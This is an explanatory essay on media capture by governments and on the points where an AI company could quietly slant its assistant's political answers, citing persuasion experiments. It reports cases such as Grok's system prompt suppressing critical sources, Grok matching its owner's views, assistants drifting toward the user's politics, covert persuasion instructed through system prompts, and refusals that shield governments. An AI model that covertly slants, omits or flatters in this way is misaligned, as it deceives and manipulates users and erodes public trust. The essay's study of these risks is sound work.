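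Some of the contracts have since come out. *Az Origo fél év alatt félmilliárdot, a Pesti Srácok kétszázmilliót szakított* (Német, 2026) uses documents that the Hungarian news site 444 obtained after a freedom-of-information request by Transparency International. Between April and December 2025 the prime minister's cabinet office spent at least 9 billion forints, more than €20 million, on advertising in newspapers and news sites, mostly ones close to Fidesz. Origo received the most. Német also lists regulatory favours that helped the owners of pro-government outlets keep them alive, including biased media regulation and an exemption from competition review for the merger that brought many of the outlets together.

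In June the publisher Mediaworks announced that it would turn Magyar Nemzet and twelve county papers into weeklies. Simicska had closed the original Magyar Nemzet in 2018, and a pro-government daily took over its name the next year. If readers and private advertisers had wanted these papers at their former size, losing state money should not have shrunk them so quickly. Their rapid decline is further evidence against the audience explanation, though some readers may also have lost interest in a defeated party's newspapers.

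Demand has also changed on the other side. *Obalili Orbána i wpadli w pułapkę. Paradoks wolnych mediów na Węgrzech*, on the Polish news site naTemat, reports that Hungary's independent media have lost viewers and donors since the change of government. Some of their audience evidently came for opposition to Orbán and left after he lost power.

### Argentina, 1998 to 2007

Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011), in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, compared each of Argentina's four main national newspapers with itself from month to month. Unlike Hungary's outlets, these newspapers did not change owners suddenly. A research assistant measured how much of every front page between April 1998 and December 2007 dealt with corruption scandals in the national government. The government provided advertising data through an Argentine anti-corruption organisation, and for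 the earliest months the two economists themselves measured the advertisements in the papers.

Newspapers gave corruption less space in months when they received more government advertising. An increase of one standard deviation, or 260,000 pesos at 2000 prices, was associated with a reduction in coverage of 0.23 of a front page that month. This is a large difference, since the average paper devoted only about half a front page a month to government corruption.

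Some of this must reflect political sympathy. Página 12, on the left, got on well with President Néstor Kirchner and badly with Carlos Menem, while the reverse held for the financial daily Ámbito Financiero. To remove such lasting affinities, Di Tella and Franceschelli compared months within the same paper under the same president. That comparison produced the figure of 0.23, and without it the estimate is more than twice as large. When they also allowed each paper's relationship with each president to drift over time, the estimate fell to about 0.14 and was only weakly significant. These controls may remove more than ideology, though, because they would also remove the effect of a deal that lasted a whole presidency.

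The favoured newspapers gave the stories less space. With the statistical controls included, they did not break fewer stories or fail to run ones that others had published. Government advertising had no relation to front-page coverage of scandals in the police, the church or the trade unions.

Readers may be the reason, because corruption stories sold newspapers, at least for the two largest, Clarín and La Nación. Assuming for the sake of argument that their correlations were causal, Di Tella and Franceschelli calculated that removing one front page of corruption coverage would take 1.15 million pesos of advertising and lose the paper about 2.07 million pesos in sales. The trade would be profitable only if each unsold copy, priced at 1.15 pesos, saved the publisher at least 0.51 pesos in printing and other costs. Audience demand therefore discourages such trades, as well as being a rival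 explanation for slant, and a newspaper loses less by shortening a story than by dropping it.

Di Tella and Franceschelli do not claim to have shown cause and effect. A ministry may dislike placing its advertisements beside stories about its own corruption, or a big scandal may sell so many copies that private advertisers fill the space. Di Tella and Franceschelli could not use private firms' advertising as a benchmark, as Szeidl and Szucs did, partly because Argentine companies also had reasons to fear the government. After officials stopped advertising in the critical magazine Noticias and it sued, its private advertising halved, according to its editor, while its circulation grew.

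Advertising may not have been the main favour Clarín received. Government advertisements made up less than 5% of the newspaper's advertising. But when foreign creditors threatened to take over its owner, the Clarín group, after the 2002 devaluation, Congress capped foreign stakes in cultural businesses at 30%. The government also extended the group's cable-television licences by ten years. Di Tella and Franceschelli quote *The Economist*, which noted in 2006 that Clarín tended to back the government. Their statistics do not measure the cap or the licence extension.

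### American newspapers and the 1996 Telecommunications Act

The statistical studies that come closest to coverage traded for regulation are about the United States' Telecommunications Act of 1996, which, among other things, loosened the limits on how many television stations one company could own. Some newspaper companies also owned television stations and stood to gain from the change, while others did not. *Corporate ownership and news bias* (Gilens and Hertzman, 2000) compared how the two groups of newspapers reported on the law and found substantial differences that followed the owners' financial interests.

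The design rules out audience taste fairly well as an explanation, because readers in one city are unlikely to have had stronger views on television ownership limits than readers in another merely because their local paper's parent company owned stations elsewhere. It is weaker at ruling out the companies' own beliefs. Companies that own both newspapers and television stations may be larger and more hostile to regulation in general, and might have covered the change favourably even if they had nothing to gain.

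Snider and Page, in *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands*, studied another part of the same law, which gave existing television broadcasters free use of radio spectrum worth between $11 billion and $70 billion. The broadcasters lobbied hard against critics who called it a giveaway. Snider and Page also conclude that owners' economic interests affected the news, but they warn against generalising from a case with such unusually high stakes.

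Most such cases would leave less evidence. *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands* argues that interest groups and politicians have every reason to cooperate in ways nobody can verify, and that news bias poses the same problem. The 1996 law may have been a partial exception, because broadcasters stood to gain a lot and had to act fast. The paper recommends that regulators stop demanding a "smoking gun" and accept the appearance of bias as evidence. That would catch more bargains, but it would also condemn owners who resisted a conflict of interest.

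In both studies, the owners' reporting favoured a law that benefited them directly, which is half of a favour exchange. Neither study shows the other half, that members of Congress voted for the law because newspapers or broadcasters had covered it or them favourably. The favourable coverage may have worked much like lobbying, by making the law easier to pass.

### Evidence that readers matter more than owners

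Research on ordinary American newspapers has found that owners have much less influence. In *What Drives Media Slant* (2007, published in *Econometrica* in 2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro measured each newspaper's slant by comparing its language with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. They then estimated how much slant would maximise each paper's profits, given its readers' politics. Readers preferred papers that shared their views, and papers adjusted their slant accordingly. Reader preferences accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity for far less.

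This is good evidence that owners did not cause most of the slant in these newspapers. But it leaves most of the variation unexplained, and it concerns a steady lean towards one party. A newspaper could keep the same Republican or Democratic vocabulary while shortening one story about a minister. An owner who did this once in exchange for a favour would barely affect the average.

Szeidl and Szucs discuss two historical studies of the American press. Maria Petrova's *Newspapers and Parties* (2011) found that growth in private advertising made newspapers more independent. *Do Newspapers Serve the State?* (2015), by Matthew Gentzkow and three colleagues, looked for influence by the party in power between 1869 and 1928 and found essentially no evidence of capture.

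These results are more consistent with the Hungarian ones than they first appear. The newspapers Petrova studied gained independence because they had many advertisers, whereas the state was the largest advertiser in Orbán's Hungary. A government with a modest budget can't easily buy the favour of many solvent newspapers, as economists' models of media capture also predict. Bátorfy and Urbán argue that Hungary's media were easier to capture because two or three large outlets dominated most parts of the market.

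### From advertising to approvals

The sudden changes in Hungary justify the claim that state-owned firms moved their advertising because of who owned the outlets. At Origo, the change of control very probably caused the fall in corruption coverage too. The further inference that outlets changed their coverage in return for advertising rests on the two changing together, in stages, at the same outlets. A new owner with strong convictions could have produced the same pattern without any agreement, so Szeidl and Szucs needed a model to distinguish the two explanations.

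Researchers studied Hungary and Argentina because people already suspected favouritism there, so these findings are weak evidence of how common such bargains are elsewhere.

AI companies are more likely to want merger approvals, contracts or lighter rules than state advertising, and Szeidl and Szucs's method is hard to apply to those favours. They could compare thousands of advertising decisions by state-owned firms with thousands by private ones. A merger approval is a single decision, and no private firm rules on the same merger to provide a benchmark. The assistants' answers would be easier to study, since an outsider can put the same question to several assistants before and after such a decision.

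## How an owner can change what an assistant says about a government

After Telekom replaced Origo's editor, the site carried fewer stories about corruption. An AI company has no single editor to replace, but it can change an assistant's answers at seven points, from the model's training text to the assistant's memory of the person asking. The table gives a rough estimate of what each change requires. Companies don't publish these figures, so the estimates are based on the cases below and on how companies generally build these products.

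| Point of influence | Time and cost | Who must know | What outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | months, very expensive | a large data and training team | answers that differ between languages or releases |
| Post-training | days to weeks, moderate | some researchers and the people who rate answers | a different tone in a new version |
| System prompt | minutes to hours, almost free | one or two people | a sudden change, or the wording itself if it leaks |
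| Retrieval | hours to days, cheap | a few engineers | the sources an answer cites, but not those it leaves out |
| Output filters | hours to days, cheap | a few engineers | stock replies |
| Refusal policy | hours to weeks, cheap | a policy team and whoever carries out its decision | repeated refusals on the same subject |
| Memory of the user | days to weeks, moderate | a product team | very little, unless users compare answers |

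### Training text

An owner who needs a merger approved by July would not start by changing the training text, because training takes months and might not produce a model that flatters a particular minister.

A government can use this route without an owner's help by filling the web with its own text, which AI companies then collect. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced how this happens in six linked studies, five of them on China. They searched an open collection of web text, of the kind developers use for training, for passages that closely matched news the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found about 3.1 million matching documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the collection and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and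 political institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a company that blocked those sites would still have collected most of the copied text.

Researchers gave Llama 2, a fairly small model that anyone can download, extra training on 6,400 scripted articles. Its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, so exposure to Chinese news in general does not explain the whole result. The researchers advise caution in their summary, Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, because recently added text influences a model more than earlier text does.

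Outsiders cannot retrain ChatGPT or Claude with different text, so the researchers compared languages instead. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants then read the answers in unlabelled pairs, with both answers in the same language, and picked the one more favourable to China's government. They chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance.

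The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more using its language instead of English tilted answers in its government's favour. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the work on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this tilt. The correlation could have other causes, but the Llama 2 experiment makes the training text a likely one.

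Waight and her colleagues found no evidence that governments had been trying to influence the models, though they expect some to try. Their research is useful to an owner mainly as an excuse. If a government controls its country's press and an assistant praises that government in the country's language, the company can blame the web text the assistant was trained on, and it may be right.

### Post-training

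Post-training is a cheaper way to change a model because it needs far fewer examples. Timoneda cites research in which 1,000 to 13,000 examples were enough to teach a model to follow kinds of instructions it had never seen. The developer also writes rules about what counts as a good answer to a political question, and human raters apply them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish versions of their rules, so readers can check whether these mention governments, but they can't see the thousands of individual ratings.

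Ordinary post-training seems to leave most of a model's political leanings in place. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared three families of open models with the texts they were trained on. On eight policy issues, the models' positions closely followed those in the texts (a correlation of 0.88). In the one family whose post-training data they could examine, the leanings were present before post-training and remained afterwards. Eight issues is a small sample, but the result suggests that an owner who wants a different lean must train for it deliberately, so some researchers would know about it.

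China's rules for public AI services, in force since 2023, require their output to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese companies have to train their models to do this. When Messing compared nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave the answers most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Some of its English answers used state-media phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". In the Llama 2 experiment, Chinese state media had its largest effect on answers in Chinese, so something else has probably also influenced a model that is just as favourable in English. That influence may have come from DeepSeek's post-training or from a much larger share of Chinese text in the training data.

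### System prompt

An owner can change an assistant's answers most quickly by editing its system prompt, because the prompt is a few paragraphs of ordinary language. Most of the documented cases involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI).

In February 2025, while Musk was working for the Trump administration, users discovered that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said reviewers had missed the change. This is the closest recorded case to the invented June answer, because the instruction removed unwelcome material about a sitting president without adding anything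 false. Nobody has shown that xAI received anything for it, and Musk had his own reasons to want such sources ignored.

The second episode began at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025. Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of X, Musk's social network, whatever they had asked about. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt by an unnamed person who had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, to tighten its checks and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

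Outsiders had no way to tell whether both explanations were true. If they are, one employee could change what Grok told all its users about politics without the owner's knowledge. If either is false, a company can alter its assistant's political answers and blame an employee when someone notices.

Musk was open about the July changes. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes a user who asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation and got the answer "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. In the same weeks, xAI instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from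 the media were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction, but restored it a week later.

The New York Times tested these instructions by giving Grok its successive system prompts and asking it the same 41 political questions each time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. This let the reporters attribute differences in the answers to xAI's wording. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, on subjects such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

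Broad instructions about ideology evidently have wide-ranging and unpredictable effects. An instruction about one rail contract would be easier to control, but its purpose would be obvious if it leaked.

A company may add more text to a request than the prompt it publishes. In October 2026 the design studio Convovo, led by the Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, tested Grok through xAI's interface for programmers. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a request included about 1,240 extra tokens (fragments of text), perhaps 900 words, that the researchers could neither read nor remove. These may have been instructions or something mundane.

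### Retrieval and the choice of sources

The same study is the best evidence that web search can determine an assistant's political answer. The researchers asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate. With web search on, Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. When the researchers repeated the question for 30 races with search off, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, but Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat the other three times.

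Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is in the model itself and that Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. Grok's search results included a conservative Christian voting guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. The study does not show why Grok found these sources. Someone at xAI may have favoured them, or Grok may have learned to search that way in post-training.

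The forced choice also exaggerates what ordinary users meet. The consumer apps refused the question, and Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the test does not reflect ChatGPT. (Parikh says that simple prompts got past the apps' refusals and produced similar recommendations.)

An assistant can also search for its owner's opinions without any order from the owner. In July 2025 xAI admitted, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it sometimes searched for the views of xAI or Musk to match them. The company added an instruction for Grok to rely on independent analysis.

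For the minister in the invented case, retrieval would be the natural place to act. If the search stops returning the auditor's report, the model cannot quote it, but every source the user sees is genuine. A rival newspaper could still notice that the assistant had stopped linking to its story, since publishers track where their readers come from.

### Filters and the America.gov chatbot

In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's app could watch a filter replace answers on subjects forbidden in China. The app would write part of an answer, then erase it and display a stock reply. Users usually cannot see such replacements happen.

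America.gov shows how little outsiders can learn from such a reply. The Trump administration launched the website on 29 September 2026. Its chatbot answers questions about the government and runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok. On the first day, the chatbot contradicted Trump on the 2020 election, the attack on the Capitol, climate change and whether he could run again in 2028.

*Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. It started refusing to discuss the 2020 election, Trump's impeachments or his felony convictions, calling them "political questions". The next morning it refused to tell an Axios reporter who won in 2020, although it answered some of the reporter's colleagues. By that evening the reporter was getting the original answers again (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's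 AI chatbot who won in 2020*). Meanwhile, the chatbot kept contradicting Trump about inflation, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offered Lotz several harmless explanations. A question on the border of what the model treats as too political may get an answer one time and a refusal the next. Gemini and Grok may handle it differently, and the site reuses some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance might be responsible, but added that the guardrails could be aligning the answers with what the president wants. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site.

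The headline on Weissert's report says the White House made the chatbot stop answering. The timing and the list of refused subjects suggest that somebody changed a setting, but the refusals were patchy and some soon stopped. A firm order to protect the president would have produced more consistent and lasting refusals. The government runs the site, so no company traded anything here. The episode matters because the administration, its contractors, Google and xAI all had some part in the service, and reporters covering it could not establish whether any of them had changed the answers, or at which step.

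### Refusal policy

A company can make its assistant refuse questions through post-training, the system prompt or filters, and often has a good reason to do so. Wrong answers about voting do real harm, and before the 2024 elections Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer, describing this as caution. *LLMs as voting advice machines* reports that Gemini 3 Flash refused 92% of requests for voting advice, while Grok 4.1 Fast refused 7%. How often an assistant refuses such requests is a decision its company makes and can change.

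The decision can also vary with the language of the question. Timoneda cites a study in which Urman and Makhortykh found that Google's consumer chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, but only 19% in English. The people most affected by Putin's government were the ones least likely to get an answer. Google may have had less confidence in its Russian answers, or wanted to keep Russian disinformation out of them, or wanted to avoid trouble with the Russian authorities. The percentages fit all three. (Assistants also refuse more often to criticise restrictive governments when the questions are in English, as the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found in a study described in Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026).)

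Refusals and omissions are the easiest favours to deny because neither contains a false statement. If an assistant invents a success for the minister, the auditor can prove it wrong and ask the company how it happened. If the assistant leaves out the rail contract, the company can truthfully reply that short answers leave things out. If it refuses to answer, the company can point to a rule that it applies to everyone.

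Even a strictly applied rule can favour one side. Refusing all questions about ministers' records protects a minister with a bad record and harms one with a good record. A company could adopt such a rule when it suited the government and later defend it as neutral. Bezos and Soon-Shiong ended their newspapers' endorsements in much the same way, citing a reasonable-sounding principle shortly before the 2024 presidential election.

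Outsiders can test whether a general rule explains an assistant's refusals by looking for exceptions. If the assistant declines to discuss a minister but will discuss her opponent, or declines only in one language, the rule does not explain the refusals. If it declines to discuss either politician, the only evidence left is the date the rule began.

### Memory of the user

Many assistants now keep notes on what a user has told them and use those notes in later answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, tested whether this affects political answers. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five American states asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated the answers for partisan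 slant without being told whether memory was on.

With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. Only 2 of 576 answers recommended a candidate outright, and the sources and tone hardly changed, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. These are preliminary results from a few days in one campaign, and the most likely cause is the well-known tendency of language models to agree with the user.

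Nobody has documented an owner using an assistant's memory of its users to help a government. If one did, outsiders would find the slant harder to detect. Newspaper readers can discuss the same front page, but a slant that depended on the user would be missing entirely from some people's answers. A researcher with a new account would see only the answers the assistant gives when it has no memory of the user.

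### The same order at a newspaper

A newspaper owner who wants the auditor left out of the story has to tell an editor, who may object. The alleged orders at Walla had to pass through its chief executive, and Soon-Shiong's editorials editor resigned. Once the paper is published, rivals, the auditor and the minister's opponents can all read the same page, and libraries keep copies. Di Tella and Franceschelli could measure coverage on Argentine front pages years after publication.

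At an AI company, the order might reach one engineer, who may see only a reworded instruction or a change to a list of sources and not know that a merger is pending. Each user then sees a slightly different answer, because models generate text partly at random, so a missing sentence about the auditor looks like ordinary variation.

Engineers can object and leak, as editors do. Outsiders can also check an assistant in a way that newspaper readers can't check a newspaper, by asking it the same question a thousand times and counting how often its answers mention the auditor. But they can only test the assistant as it is today. Anyone who suspects in July that the answers changed in June needs answers saved before June, or the company's own records. The New York Times could recreate earlier versions of Grok because xAI had begun publishing its system prompts after the embarrassment in May.

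## How far an assistant could move opinions and votes

If a company drops the auditor's criticism from its assistant's answers, the minister gains only if those answers change how readers think or vote. Such effects are hard to measure in any medium, because people tend to choose outlets that already share their politics. A newspaper that backs Labour may have many Labour readers without having persuaded any of them. The best evidence on newspapers and television comes from times when an outlet changed sides or reached a new place. With assistants, researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a slanted one.

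### What newspapers and television have achieved

Researchers for the British Election Panel Study interviewed the same voters four times between 1992 and The Sun's endorsement of Labour in March 1997, and again after the election. *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power* (Ladd and Lenz, 2009) uses these interviews to compare the 211 voters who read The Sun or one of three smaller papers that also declared for Labour that year (the Daily Star, the Independent and the Financial Times) with the 1,382 who read other papers or none. Between the 1992 and 1997 elections, Labour's vote rose by 19.4 points among readers of the four papers and by 10.8 points among everyone else.

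The difference is 8.6 points. Readers can't have picked these papers for their new politics, because interviewers had already recorded what people read when the papers announced their endorsements, and none of the papers had leaked its plans. The groups differed somewhat in class, education and political knowledge. After adjusting for more than twenty such characteristics in several ways, Ladd and Lenz got estimates between 8.6 and 14 points. For the 102 people who had read one of the papers at every earlier interview, the estimates ran from 12.7 to 25.7 points. The highest estimate is very imprecise because the group is so small, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 8 to 43 points. The papers' news coverage also became warmer with the endorsements, so the data can't separate the two effects.

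Readers of the four newspapers made up about 13% of the sample, so persuading 8.6 to 14% of them would have moved between 1% and 2% of all votes. Labour won by more than 12 points, so it would have won without them. Ladd and Lenz also cite published accounts that Rupert Murdoch ordered the switch himself, partly because Tony Blair had offered him a friendly regulatory environment. Blair denied any deal, and the Leveson Inquiry found no express one. If the accounts are right, Ladd and Lenz measured how an exchange of political support for regulatory favours affected votes.

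Television gives a second yardstick, because Fox News reached some American cable systems earlier than others. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared how the towns voted and estimated that the channel shifted the 2000 presidential vote by about half a percentage point towards George W. Bush, as Gerber, Karlan and Bergan report in *Does the Media Matter?* That shift is small, but 537 votes in Florida decided the election. DellaVigna and Kaplan, who return to the subject in *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, estimate that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers. The range is wide largely because the estimate depends on how viewers are counted.

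Readers also take an outlet's politics into account. Chiang and Knight (2009), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used daily surveys of about 32,000 newspaper readers from the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns. They compared readers interviewed before their paper's endorsement with readers interviewed after it. They also estimated how predictable each endorsement was from the paper's ownership and its readers' politics. The New York Times, for instance, had an estimated 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat, and its endorsement of Al Gore in 2000 won over less than 1% of its readers. Surprising endorsements that year, by the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times, each won over about 3%. When Chiang and Knight averaged all endorsements together, they found no clear effect.

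The result weakened when they allowed for separate trends among each newspaper's readers, so it is only suggestive. But the explanation is plausible, since people discount a recommendation when they know its source and can't discount a lean they don't know about. Chatbots seem to work the same way. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of common economic misconceptions, and it was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. An owner who wants to trade favourable answers therefore needs the assistant to keep a reputation for neutrality. Elon Musk's public promises to fix Grok's politics may have reduced its influence over anyone who disagrees with him.

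### What chatbots do when told to persuade

In three sets of experiments, researchers instructed chatbots to change people's minds and recorded opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed a policy issue with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes. Hause Lin and colleagues tested support for candidates in a paper that Vargiu and Nai (2025) review in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Before the 2024 American election, Lin's participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and the team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots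 with human persuaders on ten British policy issues.

| Experiment | Participants | Average shift straight after the conversation | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 points | 36–42% after one month, for one model |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 (US presidential race) | 2,306 | 2 to 3 points | about a third after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923, including a fundraising experiment | 12.9 points, among people who answered again later | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

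These are points on a scale of agreement or support, and they don't translate directly into votes. An average shift of nine points can come from many people moving slightly, even if most of them don't change sides.

Support for candidates was harder to shift than views on policy. Trump's supporters moved towards Harris by almost four points, and opposition voters in Canada and Poland shifted by up to ten, according to *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report in The Star. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where fewer people had a settled view, Lin's team found double-digit shifts. Even the shift of almost four points towards Harris is large compared with the effect of political advertising on vote choice, which Vargiu and Nai put at less than one percentage point.

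The chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying information. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible, and the best post-training method raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added at most one point. An AI company's staff therefore already control the most effective methods, the system prompt and post-training. The most persuasive settings also produced more false statements, which would make it harder for a company to deny having done a favour.

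In the 2026 experiments, which show the upper end of the range, chatbots were more persuasive than elite human debaters. The human persuaders included 56 such debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved it 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the chatbot that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap closed when the researchers made the chatbot write as slowly and briefly as a person, about 55 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. Chatbots also increased donations to Save the Children, relative to a control group, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, though neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

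Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that if every campaign can use the same persuasive models, power may pass to the companies that supply them, because those companies decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. A company could, for example, refuse to help one side write its case without ever addressing voters itself.

These effects depend on people taking part in the conversation. The researchers paid participants to do so, and the typical conversation in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes. Lin's participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence: Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). A company that campaigned this openly for a minister could not expect to keep the bargain secret.

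### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something much closer to a hidden favour in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant with web search, a phone app and a choice of two commercial models, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant before the researchers randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks.

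One group kept the ordinary assistant. For another group, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The assistant could do this in passing, at most once per conversation. The remaining group used the ordinary assistant for the eight weeks and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

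Velez and colleagues treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument moved that vote about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while a single open conversation moved it 21 points. The margin of error for the covert estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. On a fuller three-question measure, covert argument had a small, barely statistically significant effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

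The assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of the users had never seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject during the experiment. People who did see the arguments changed their opinions little, by an estimated fifth as much as people in the open conversation. The assistant typically wrote 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users whose habits gave the assistant more chances to raise the subject received more than twice as many arguments as users who gave it few, but were no more persuaded.

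Compared with people who had the ordinary assistant, users of the altered one rated it slightly more biased and more eager to persuade them, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent didn't measurably change. Velez and colleagues infer that a company faces a trade-off, since pushing harder would persuade more people but alienate more customers.

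This is the most relevant experiment for a favour exchange because a company trading answers for a merger approval has to hide the trade. An open endorsement by ChatGPT or Gemini would attract journalists and the minister's opponents within hours. It would also reveal the product's political leaning, which, if Chiang and Knight are right, would make anything the assistant later said on the minister's behalf less persuasive. The small covert figure is therefore a better starting point than the 21 points.

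Another test in the same study suggests a larger effect. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they instructed at random either to take a favourable view or to weigh the pros and cons evenly. The favourable version moved opinions about five times as far as the covert arguments on basic income did, and just under half as far as the open conversation. About 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. The invented case is closer to this test than to a remark about basic income during a conversation about holiday budgets, because the user asks what the minister has achieved and the assistant doesn't need to steer the conversation.

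Direct questions about politics are rare, though. Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, which Velez and colleagues cite, put elections and voting at 0.51% of American conversations with Claude and requests for a voting recommendation at 0.01%. Politics, public policy and social issues together came to 5.75%. The people who do ask tend to follow politics closely and to have firm opinions. (This is compatible with the higher figures in the AP-NORC poll, because a voter who asks once in a campaign adds almost nothing to the share of conversations.)

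### Omission, trust and time

None of these experiments tested an assistant that left something out. The chatbots all added arguments, which made users suspicious. Users would have nothing to notice in an answer that skips the auditor's criticism, so the commercial penalty would probably be lower. The effect on opinion might be lower too, since persuasion seems to come from the number of claims people hear. As a crude guess, if leaving out a claim has the same effect as adding one, 0.3 points on the 100-point scale, an answer that drops three critical claims would help the minister by about one point among the people who asked. The 0.3 figure comes from conversations designed to persuade, and it may not hold for omissions.

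Participants in the covert experiment had used the assistant for only a month, not for years, and knew they were in a study in which they might meet persuasive material. Those who trusted it before the covert arguments began moved about three times as far as those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Habitual readers of The Sun and the other three British newspapers moved further than readers in general, which offers some support for the idea that familiarity matters. But habitual readers also saw more of the coverage, so trust may not be the reason.

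Eight weeks is short compared with a government's term. In the weekly surveys, the effect of covert argument did not grow over time, which counts against the idea that small doses accumulate. The experiments show more consistently that effects fade. Most of the nearly 13-point effect in the 2026 persuasion study had disappeared within ten months. In the covert study, people with an opening for a basic-income argument in the 24 hours before the final survey moved about three times as far as the average, although Velez and colleagues made that comparison afterwards and warn against reading it as causal. If influence fades this quickly, a slant in the last days of a campaign would be worth more to a minister than the same slant a year earlier, while a permanent slant would keep renewing its influence as it faded.

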